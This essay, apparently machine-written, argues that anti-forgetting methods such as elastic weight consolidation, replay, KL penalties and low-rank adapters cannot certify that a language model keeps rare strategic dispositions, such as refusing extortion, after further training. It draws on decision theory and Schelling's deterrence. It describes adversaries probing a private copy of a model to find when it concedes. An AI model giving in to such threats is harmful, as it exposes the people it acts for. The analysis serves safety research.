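# Why anti-forgetting techniques cannot certify that a model keeps its rarely used strategic dispositions

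## What are strategic dispositions, and why do they matter most in situations nobody has tested?

Developers train a large language model in stages, first to predict text, then to follow instructions and behave in ways they have chosen, and often then to write better code or carry out longer tasks. Every stage changes the same numerical weights, so a stage meant to improve one ability can weaken a behaviour learned in an earlier one. Researchers call this forgetting, and most of their many methods for limiting it rely on samples. A developer collects inputs on which the old behaviour matters, trains the model so that its answers to them stay roughly as they were, and then tests it on more inputs of the same kind.

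A strategic disposition is how an agent would act when dealing with other agents that predict it, threaten it, copy it or make binding commitments about how they will treat it. An agent is anything that chooses between acts, such as a person, a state or a piece of software. The situations where these dispositions matter most hardly ever occur. For example, a model that acts for a company may one day face an extortionist who holds a copy of its weights, or another AI system that has irreversibly committed itself to a demand.

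Dispositions are difficult to verify mostly because they are defined by what would happen under given conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. A language model's disposition has the same form. For an input *x* and a possible response *a*, the model's weights determine a probability *p*(*a* | *x*). The model's disposition towards threats is the set of values of *p*(concede | *x*) across all inputs in which somebody threatens it. The weights fix those values even for inputs that nobody has ever typed. Two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can therefore agree on every input that has occurred so far and still differ on the next one.

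### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

How an agent responds to a predictor or a copy of itself depends in part on how it counts the consequences of an act. Philosophers have three main rival accounts of how an agent should count them, and a puzzle called Newcomb's problem shows how the accounts differ. Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb.

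*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

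| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is equally strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the opaque box.

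Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full. Taking only the opaque box yields an expected *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes yields an expected *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by exactly $1,000 whatever *q* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

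Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) judges an act by what follows if every instance of the agent's decision procedure gives the same output. An accurate predictor has something like a working model of that procedure, so the FDT agent treats its own choice and her forecast as outputs of the same procedure. It therefore compares the same two figures as EDT and takes one box.

EDT and FDT part company over the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself harms nobody. Smoking is bad news, so the standard EDT agent abstains, even though abstaining cannot remove the lesion. The CDT agent smokes. So does the FDT agent, because a lesion is not running anybody's decision procedure. (Some versions of EDT avoid the result, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, though those versions also take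 both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

The prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a thought experiment for people, but it is the case closest to deployed software, because a developer can start a thousand instances of one checkpoint in an afternoon. Two agents who reason identically choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Agents that follow causal decision theory defect, since neither one's choice affects the other's, and they get $1,000 each. Agents that follow evidential or functional decision theory cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

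Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. The paper *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes EDT and CDT as the two most influential schools and says their recommendations differ mainly in exotic problems with a highly accurate predictor. The standard objection to CDT is that agents who take one box end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, its defenders reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who took one box would still have done better by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for a predicted act, whatever the reasoning behind it, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

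The debate is unresolved, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT through a chain of cases. It starts with a lesion that affects the desire to smoke, where nearly everyone thinks smoking is the right choice. It then moves to a lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses, a Newcomb problem with one prediction for all participants, and finally the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who rejects CDT in the last case must say where in the chain they began to disagree. The paper also argues that FDT should recommend smoking even when the lesion affects the decision rule, and that in its own concrete version of Newcomb's problem, the objection that CDT agents end up poorer would apply equally to FDT agents.

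A developer doesn't need to settle which decision theory is correct before asking whether a model will keep its disposition, because later training can remove whichever disposition the developer chose. Even a developer who accepts CDT can have reason to train a model to take one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while holding that the act itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a CDT agent would gladly make a binding promise to one-box if offered the chance before the forecast, because the promise would then cause the predictor to fill the box. Training a model is the same kind of preparation, since it happens before anyone forecasts what the model will do and influences the forecast. A developer who prefers EDT or FDT has an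 even more direct reason to train for one-boxing, and one who thinks a model should take both boxes will want that disposition to last.

### Threats and commitments

Opponents who make demands are more common than predictors with boxes of money, and later work on them builds on the economist Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling starts from the idea that a bargainer can constrain an opponent by binding himself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows he would go higher. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more than $16,000 is now true, so the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale.

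Bargaining can fail when both sides can commit themselves this way. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter. A signature binds the writer at once, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If each signs before the other's letter comes, there is no sale, because they have committed to incompatible positions.

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes the same accident with software in place of letters. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, both may lock in 60%, and their demands would then total 120% of the resource. The Center doubts that the AIs could always avoid this by making their commitments conditional, so that each successor demands 60% unless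 the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. An AI that will visibly drop its demand when it meets an incompatible one gives its opponent a reason to make one, so it may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

A threat is a commitment to react in a particular way to what somebody else does. Schelling reserves the word for cases in which the agent would prefer not to carry the threat out if it came to that. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would call them anyway. She makes a threat if she says she will blow up the house with both of them inside, and the trespasser will believe her only if she has somehow left herself no way out.

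The target of a threat can commit itself in advance to the act the threatener wants to prevent, make itself unreachable, or appear too obstinate to care. Timing matters a great deal, and Schelling insists that obstinacy works only before the threatener has committed himself. After that, it only ensures that both sides suffer. The target's protection therefore depends on how the threatener, before anything has happened, expects it to act. To form that expectation, the threatener tries to forecast the target's disposition.

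The main proposal in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, the safe Pareto improvement, is meant to make such collisions less damaging. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. Suppose two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor system. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their demands add up to 130%, so if nothing changes, the device goes off. Under what the agenda calls renegotiation, both keep their demands, but each adds a clause: if the demands clash and the other side has a similar clause, fall back on an ordinary struggle for control with no doomsday device. This avoids the worst outcome without either side giving up bargaining power. A surrogate goal serves the same purpose. The agent adopts an extra goal that can be thwarted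 without harming its principal, and defends it just as it would the real one, so that a threatener has reason to target the substitute.

Both devices depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances. The other side in a renegotiation wants to know that the agent has not raised its demands because it expects renegotiation to soften the outcome. The agenda proposes a condition called participation independence, under which the agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. Under a second candidate condition, foreknowledge independence, the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known of the refusal beforehand. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known. Each condition compares demands across two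 negotiations, one of which did not take place. The formal results the agenda builds on also assume that agents can verify one another's counterfactual behaviour precisely. The agenda lists this among the assumptions to relax or better understand, which is understandable because such behaviour is hard to check in a single language model, even for the people who trained it.

The agenda says that agents advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that an early system or a person might still hastily rule them out. In one example, a well-meaning developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then leaves no human to ask, so the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda also says that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An agent does not move towards the right view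 of Newcomb's problem just by becoming more capable, because its existing view looks fine by its own standards. If that is right, a developer cannot count on later training to repair a disposition that earlier training damaged.

### A deterrent that works leaves no record

"A successful threat is one that is not carried out," Schelling wrote, contrasting it with a promise, which has to be carried out when it succeeds. In his later essay *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he similarly distinguished brute force, which succeeds when it is used, from the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve. The same is true of the target's disposition to resist threats. If everyone knows that an agent does not give in to extortion, nobody tries to extort it, and the disposition that deterred them never shows up in anything the agent does.

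An example shows how much room this leaves for change. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target concedes and loses 3 if the target refuses and it has to carry out the threat. If the target concedes with probability *c*, the threatener's expected gain is 10*c* − 3(1 − *c*), or 13*c* − 3, which is positive only when *c* is greater than 3/13, about 23%. Schelling's algebra gives the same condition in general form, which is that the odds of the threat succeeding must exceed the ratio of the loss to the gain. Suppose also that the threatener can estimate *c*, perhaps by testing a copy of the model.

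| Target's chance of conceding | Threatener's expected gain | Threats in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | none |
| 10% | −1.7 | none |
| 20% | −0.4 | none |
| 25% | +0.25 | one at every opportunity |
| 50% | +3.5 | one at every opportunity |

Suppose later training raises the rate at which the target gives in to threats from 0% to 20%. The developer's logs would not show this large change, because they contain no threats from before or after the training.

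The change has not yet led this threatener to make any threats, but it has cut the target's margin of safety from 23 percentage points to 3. Another small shift in the same direction will bring threats at every opportunity. Other threateners may also lose less when they carry out a threat. One that loses only 2 will threaten any target that concedes more than 2/12 of the time, or about 17%. A threatener can also reduce its own losses on purpose. Schelling showed that a threat too large for its purpose can be scaled down by committing to carry it out with some probability short of certainty. If the threatener in the example commits to a 50% chance of carrying out its threat, its expected loss from a refusal falls to 1.5 and its threshold to 1.5/11.5, or about 13%, as long as the weaker threat still frightens the target as often. The target that concedes 20% of the time is then exposed to the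 weaker threat, although it was safe from the full one, while a target that never concedes is safe from both.

The argument so far assumed that the threatener knows the target's true chance of conceding. If it doesn't, the logs carry even less information. Game theorists picture an interaction as a tree of possible moves. Given the players' plans, play follows some branches, called the equilibrium path, and never reaches the others. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct along the path. Beliefs about the other branches may be wrong, and the players never see evidence against them, however often they repeat the game. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that such errors can last even when the players observe the final outcome every time.

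In the deterrence example, threateners make no threats because they believe the target never concedes. That belief was true of the old checkpoint. The new one might concede 20% of the time, or 90%, but as long as the belief stands, nobody makes the threat that would refute it. The developer likewise has a belief about the new checkpoint that agrees with everything it has observed, but it has never observed how that checkpoint responds to a threat. The first to find out may well be an adversary who has been probing a copy in private, in which case the developer would learn of the change from the first successful extortion.

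Observers can sometimes work out off-path behaviour by reasoning instead of waiting to see it. In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a refinement in which players use what they know of one another's payoffs to form beliefs about moves they have not seen. This helps when an opponent would choose the move with the highest payoff at that point in the tree. It is harder to apply to resistance to threats. Once someone has made a credible threat, giving in often leaves the agent better off than refusing, and the disposition is valuable only because the agent would refuse anyway. An observer who reasoned from payoffs alone would predict that the agent gives in.

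### How rarity and stakes combine

A behaviour that almost never comes up is worth worrying about only if mistakes on those occasions are harmful enough to make up for their rarity. In an invented example, one interaction in ten million is a high-stakes situation, meaning one of the rare, novel interactions in which the disposition has its largest consequences. A mistake there does as much harm as a hundred million ordinary mistakes, and the agent is equally prone to err in both kinds of interaction. Over ten million interactions, the ordinary ones then contribute ten million units of potential loss and the high-stakes one contributes a hundred million, so the high-stakes one accounts for about 91% of the expected loss.

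If the developer tests the agent on 3,000 interactions drawn at random from the same traffic, the probability that the rare kind appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^3,000, or about 0.03%. In about 9,997 out of 10,000 such tests, the developer would learn nothing about the situation that accounts for most of the risk.

If the mistake did only as much harm as a hundred thousand ordinary ones, the rare case would account for about 1% of the expected harm, and a developer could reasonably spend its effort elsewhere. The conclusion depends on frequency multiplied by harm, and both are hard to estimate well for a kind of conflict that has not yet happened. The example does show that rarity alone is not a good reason to neglect a case.

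A developer can write threat scenarios instead of waiting for one to appear in traffic. The Center on Long-Term Risk intends to do this, starting with conversations over several turns and working up to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. But its researchers think it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, so failures may be rare even within this rare class of situations. They add that it's unclear how well evidence from today's systems will carry over to later ones. Written tests also cover only what their writers could imagine, and an opponent who wants the model to concede will look for wording that no test writer thought of.

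A good objection is that AI agents use strategic behaviour often, because they now routinely negotiate over prices, delivery dates and contract terms. They make demands, refuse offers and walk away, and a change in any of these habits will show up in ordinary records within days. Schelling gives the objection some support. He observed that parties who deal with each other repeatedly treat firmness in one bargain as a sign of firmness in the next, so negotiators protect their reputation in small matters.

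The objection is right that a developer will find out if capability training makes an agent concede too early when it haggles, and this is consistent with the argument about deterrence. But routine bargaining selects only for routine behavior. It involves few irrevocable commitments, few opponents with a copy of the agent's weights, and hardly any serious threats against an agent known to resist them, because such threats are unprofitable. Reputation also works between people because negotiators know that giving way on small things will weaken their position on large ones, so they take care to stay consistent. Training that adjusts a model's weights to improve its code involves no similar effort to keep its bargaining behavior consistent.

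Deterrence also fails now and then. Some threateners misjudge their target, and Schelling's calculations allow for threats failing because somebody has the payoffs wrong or the message does not get through. Those failures produce valuable records of how the agent responds, and a developer should study each one. But they come from careless or badly informed threateners, who may not resemble a careful, well-informed one.

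### What a certificate has to contain

Capability training is any later training meant to make the model better at tasks, without aiming to change its dispositions. Forgetting is the rise in a model's loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) on an earlier task's distribution after developers have trained it on something else. An anti-forgetting technique is a training method that limits this rise. Because forgetting is measured as an average over a distribution of inputs, while a strategic disposition is a set of conditionals, a model can do well on the average and still lose some of the conditionals.

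A probe is a test question or scenario whose answer somebody scores for the disposition. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the simplest kind, multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems. One asks what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy that cannot see the first player's choice. The paper labels this a question of attitude, since philosophers of different schools would answer it differently. Another asks whether Alice, who is about to face a transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The paper labels this a question of capability. A developer who trains a model to reason better should expect its answers on capability questions to get better, but has no particular reason to expect its attitudes to stay the same or improve.

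A probe of this sort also records how the model answers a quiz, whereas the disposition concerns what it would do under pressure. What people say they will do and what they actually do can differ in the same way. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarks that nations have sincerely made threats and then changed their minds when the time came to carry them out.

The tested distribution is the population of inputs from which a developer draws both probes and preservation data. The developer wants to use results on that distribution to support a certificate, which is a claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that the disposition differs by at most ε between the old and new checkpoints across a set of situations *S*. The developer specifies *S*, the permitted change ε and the confidence level 1 − δ.

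The set *S* has to be specified first, and "across *S*" has to be defined precisely, because a bound on the average change over *S* is much weaker than a bound that holds for every situation in it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one interaction in ten million is a serious threat, and that capability training changes the model's response to that threat from certain refusal to certain surrender without changing anything else. The average change over all traffic is only one ten-millionth, so any certificate about the average would still be granted even though the model had lost the disposition.

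How much change is acceptable depends on how the disposition is used. In the deterrence example, a target that starts with a 0% chance of conceding can safely rise by five percentage points, because 5% is far below the threatener's threshold of 23%. The same rise takes a target from 20% to 25% and invites every threat it had avoided. To state a useful ε, a developer must therefore know where the disposition stood before training and have some idea of what its likely opponents stand to gain and lose.

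The confidence level accounts for the chance that a sample of test situations happened to look better than the population it came from, but not for the possibility that the population was the wrong one. A developer might be 99% confident about a set of ten thousand written threat scenarios and have no statistical grounds for a claim about a kind of threat that none of them resembles. For strategic dispositions, most of the situations that matter have not occurred, and an adversary will design some of them after studying the model, so nobody can draw a random sample from them.

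## What do anti-forgetting techniques hold fixed?

Training moves a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss on the current batch of data. During capability training all of that data concerns the new task, so nothing in the calculation refers to older behaviour. An anti-forgetting technique supplies the missing reference, usually by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

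L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · P(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_new for the loss on the new task, P for a penalty on departing from the old model, and λ for the strength of that penalty. Some techniques restrict the training steps instead of adding a penalty. For each technique, we should ask which old inputs, if any, the developer used to build it.

Many of the penalties use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an old model π_old and a new model π_θ, the divergence on an input x is

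KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π_old(y | x) · log [π_old(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability. If the old model refuses some demand 90% of the time and the new one refuses it 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.23. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.31, so the direction matters. Forward KL puts the old model first, and reverse KL puts the new one first. Either figure describes one input only. To turn it into a penalty, a developer has to average over many inputs, and somebody has to choose them.

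### Penalties on moving the weights

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare to a set of springs. Each spring pulls one weight back towards the value it had after the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

The stiffness of each spring is F_i, the Fisher information for weight i:

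F_i = average, over old inputs x and responses y, of [∂ log π_old(y | x) / ∂θ_i]²

The derivative measures how much a small change to weight i would change the probability of a response. If a small change barely affects the probability of any response to the old data, F_i is close to zero and later training can move that weight far with almost no penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed pattern. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved those tasks much better, but left the network unable to learn the new ones properly. Scaling each weight's penalty by its Fisher information allowed the network to retain the earlier tasks and learn the new ones.

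Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether F_i identifies the right weights. They trained a network on a single Atari game and added random noise only to weights that, according to the Fisher estimate from that same game's data, had no effect on the network's output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell about as much as when they spread the noise over all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the estimate is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

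The penalty gives little protection to a disposition that the old data never exercises. For example, if the old data contains no threats, weights that matter only when somebody threatens the model have Fisher values near zero, so the penalty leaves them free to change. Fisher values can also be estimated from very few samples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 were enough for a stable estimate in its image-recognition networks. A random sample of that size would almost certainly miss anything as rare as a serious threat.

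Weight penalties are hard to use at the scale of current language models because, according to *MSSR* (2026), importance is difficult to estimate reliably across billions of weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, avoid computing F_i. After each task they mark the weights that moved furthest during training on it, then penalise any later movement of those weights in proportion to how far they move. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles both images and text, on five tasks in turn, ranging from medical questions to financial charts. Its average accuracy on the five tasks at the end was 67.3%, against 55.9% for the best competing method.

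The list of marked weights starts empty, so a disposition that the developer installed before the first task has no marked weights during that task unless the developer treats the installation itself as a task. An average can also hide a loss. The model's mean score on eleven general benchmarks rose from 59.5% before the five tasks to 64.3% after them, but its score on one of the eleven, a set of questions about real-world images, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

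### Replay

Replay is simpler. The developer mixes old data into the new training, so the penalty is just the loss on the old examples:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · L_replay(θ)

*MSSR* describes replay as particularly practical for language models because it only changes the data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) classes weight penalties as a special case of replay in which the developer stores the old parameters instead of the old examples.

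Developers often no longer have the old data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small instruction-following model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated replay data by prompting the original model with only the marker that opens a document. It produced text like its pretraining data, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. When they penalised the forward KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on this text, forgetting almost disappeared.

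Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Replaying web-like text is a sensible way to protect that kind of knowledge, but a much less obvious way to protect a disposition that the developer installed through conversations or negotiations, since the replay text contains neither. They claim only that if outputs on the old data stay the same, so should performance on tasks "overlapping with prior data".

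Sampling more text helps only slowly. If serious threats are as rare in the model's own writing as in the earlier traffic example, one in ten million, the developer would need to sample about seven million documents for an even chance of including one that contains a threat. That document would supply about one seven-millionth of the penalty.

Replay can also fail on the data it does cover. Marek and colleagues trained some very small models until they had almost no spare capacity, and these models could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the KL penalty. The type of loss matters too. When they replaced the Llama model's own text with text from another developer's corpus and trained on it with ordinary next-word prediction, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They attribute this to the model having to learn a second new distribution. The KL penalty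 worked on the same text because it only penalizes changes in the model's predictions.

Current practice combines both sources of data. The developers of Jupiter-N started from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), they mixed part of that data with responses that the unmodified model had generated. The mixture covers instruction following and conversation well, but it covers responses to extortion only to the extent that somebody included extortion in one of the two sets.

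### Penalties on changing the responses

A KL penalty does not need old data. In reinforcement learning a model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and they compute it on the prompts that are already passing through training:

P(θ) = average over new-task prompts x of KL(π_θ ‖ π_old)

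A KL penalty can protect skills that the model is not currently using. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos and then improved through reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, it obtained only early-game items, such as logs and planks. The paper suggests that, while getting better at chopping logs, the agent likely lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe, which it needed next.

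Luo and colleagues object that the average runs over the wrong prompts. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, so they argue that the relevant penalty is

P(θ) = average over old-task prompts x of KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)

The new-task version can replace this one only when new and old prompts are similar enough, as successive stages of a Minecraft game arguably are. In the paper's experiments, the new-task version gave no consistent benefit across three model sizes. With the 4B model, it raised final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% but lowered accuracy on tasks the model had just learned.

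Some researchers have narrowed the penalty to reduce that drawback. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the old model is imperfect, a penalty on its whole distribution of responses keeps the new model below the best accuracy it could reach. It proposes constraining only the distribution of correct responses. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a response to blackmail, because the developer would first have to define which responses count as correct.

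In distillation, an old checkpoint acts as a teacher and the developer trains the current model to match it. GLM-5, a large model from 2026, went through several stages of reinforcement learning, and its developers found that each stage could erode what earlier ones had taught. As *GLM-5* (2026) reports, they added a final stage in which the current model writes a response and receives, for each token (a word or part of a word), the score

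A = log [π_teacher(token | text so far) / π_θ(token | text so far)]

The score is positive when the old checkpoint gives the token a higher probability than the current model. Averaged over the current model's own responses, the score equals the negative reverse KL, so raising this average moves the current model closer to the old checkpoint. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the teacher in such a scheme "a memory of a previous training stage".

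But the developer consults that memory only on selected prompts, which for GLM-5 came from each teacher's training sets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar repair stage, in which the developers choose a teacher for each benchmark category by taking the checkpoint with the best validation score in that category. A disposition that belongs to no category doesn't affect the choice, so the checkpoint that is best at mathematics may already have lost that disposition.

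### Restrictions on the update

Gradient projection removes from every training step the part that would affect old inputs. Luo and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Saha, Garg and Roy as one of several that protect old tasks in this way. The idea is easiest to follow in a single layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that together span the layer's old inputs. If g is the step that ordinary training would take for one row of W, the developer takes this step instead:

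g′ = g − U Uᵀ g

The new step is perpendicular to every old input, so the layer's output on those inputs doesn't change. This is a stronger guarantee than a penalty gives, but it doesn't cover inputs that point partly in some other direction. Storing every direction would also leave little room to learn the new task, and keeping only the directions that account for most of the variation in the old data drops the rare ones first.

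Low-rank adapters, usually known by the abbreviation LoRA, limit how complex the update can be. The developer freezes the old matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + B A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they contain 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. An adapter this small can still affect most of the model's behaviour, because it changes the layer's output for every input x unless A x = 0, and almost any input has some component along the 16 directions in A. Those directions are learned from the new task, without using any old data.

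Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more of the web text. This result comes from a single small model. A developer can remove a LoRA adapter and recover the old model exactly, but while the adapter is in place, its low rank is little guide to which behaviours have changed.

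### RL's Razor

Some training limits forgetting without any added penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025; ICLR 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers supplied by someone else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. These runs used no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference.

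The old tasks were standard benchmarks. For the language models there were six:

- Hellaswag, on choosing a sensible continuation of a text
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- MMLU, on academic knowledge
- IFEval, on following instructions
- Winogrande, on working out what a pronoun refers to
- HumanEval, on writing Python code

The robot's old task was opening and closing drawers. None of these tasks shows how a model responds to a threat, a commitment or a copy of itself.

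Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of which method caused it. Training large models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so they used a small network that had learned to classify both digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was the forward KL between the old and new networks, averaged over inputs from the *new* task. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for Fisher-weighted movement of the weights and 34% for the plain sum of the movements. In the language models, the KL explained 71%.

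Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its being on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written itself. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. Discarding A and keeping B and C in proportion gives B 75% and C 25%. The KL of this distribution from the old one is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, the lowest possible for a distribution made up entirely of correct answers. Supervised examples in which the answer is always C would push the KL up to log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the lowest KL. They also calculated the ideal labels for the digit task, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement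 learning did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found the same gap. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning improved its accuracy at the game by 25.5 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. The other tasks included two safety benchmarks, which come closer to a disposition than pronouns do. But the correlation between forgetting and the KL on new-task examples was only moderate (0.52). In one comparison, the supervised run with the larger KL (48.4 against 39.3) forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

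Later work has raised further doubts. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied one factor at a time in distillation and found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate (the size of each training step), not on whether the model had written the training answers itself. Luo and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning do forget when the tasks are recent and varied. In their five-task sequence, average accuracy under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 59.3% just after each task to 48.5% at the end. The fall was still about twice as large under supervised fine-tuning, from 62.8% to 40.3%. The theory in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) relies on the link between KL and forgetting, but the paper lists that link as an assumption.

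On-policy training is therefore a sensible default for a developer who wants to limit forgetting in general. The KL on new-task inputs is also useful, because a developer can measure it without any old data. But it predicts an average over familiar benchmarks, and an example with only two weights shows that it might not reveal a change in one untested disposition.

### A counterexample with two weights

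A simple model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In this example, x₁ stands for ordinary business content and x₂ for threatening language. A positive output means that the model stands firm, and a negative output means that it gives way. The weights start at (1, 1). The old data consists of one input, (1, 0), with target 1, which the model gets right. The developer has also installed a disposition to stand firm against a pure threat, so the model returns +1 at (0, 1), an input that is not in the old data.

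Capability training now adds the input (1, 1), a routine request in angry language, with target 0. The model returns 2. Without protection, each training step lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and training ends at (0, 0). The model has then forgotten the old task and lost its disposition.

Suppose the developer replays the old data to prevent this. The old example requires w₁ = 1 and the new task requires w₁ + w₂ = 0, so the only solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1. The loss is exactly zero on both the old data and the new task. But on the input (0, 1) the output is now −1, so the model gives way to threats it used to resist. In this example, replay damages the disposition more than no protection would, because it holds w₁ fixed and the whole change has to be made in w₂.

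The other techniques lead to the same weights. If the output has random noise with variance 1, the Fisher values from the old data are 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The elastic penalty is then (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)², which doesn't restrict w₂. With squared error on the new task, the combined loss is zero only at (1, −1) for any positive λ, although training takes longer to get there when the penalty is weak. Distillation on the old input penalises the same change in output as replay does. Gradient projection removes the part of each step that lies along (1, 0), so only w₂ moves, from 1 to −1. The total update, (0, −2), has rank one, so even the smallest low-rank adapter could produce it.

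Measuring the KL on the new task would not reveal the problem, as three solutions to that task show:

| Weights | Output at (1, 1), new task | KL on new task | Output at (1, 0), old data | Output at (0, 1), disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), before training | 2 | – | 1 | +1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
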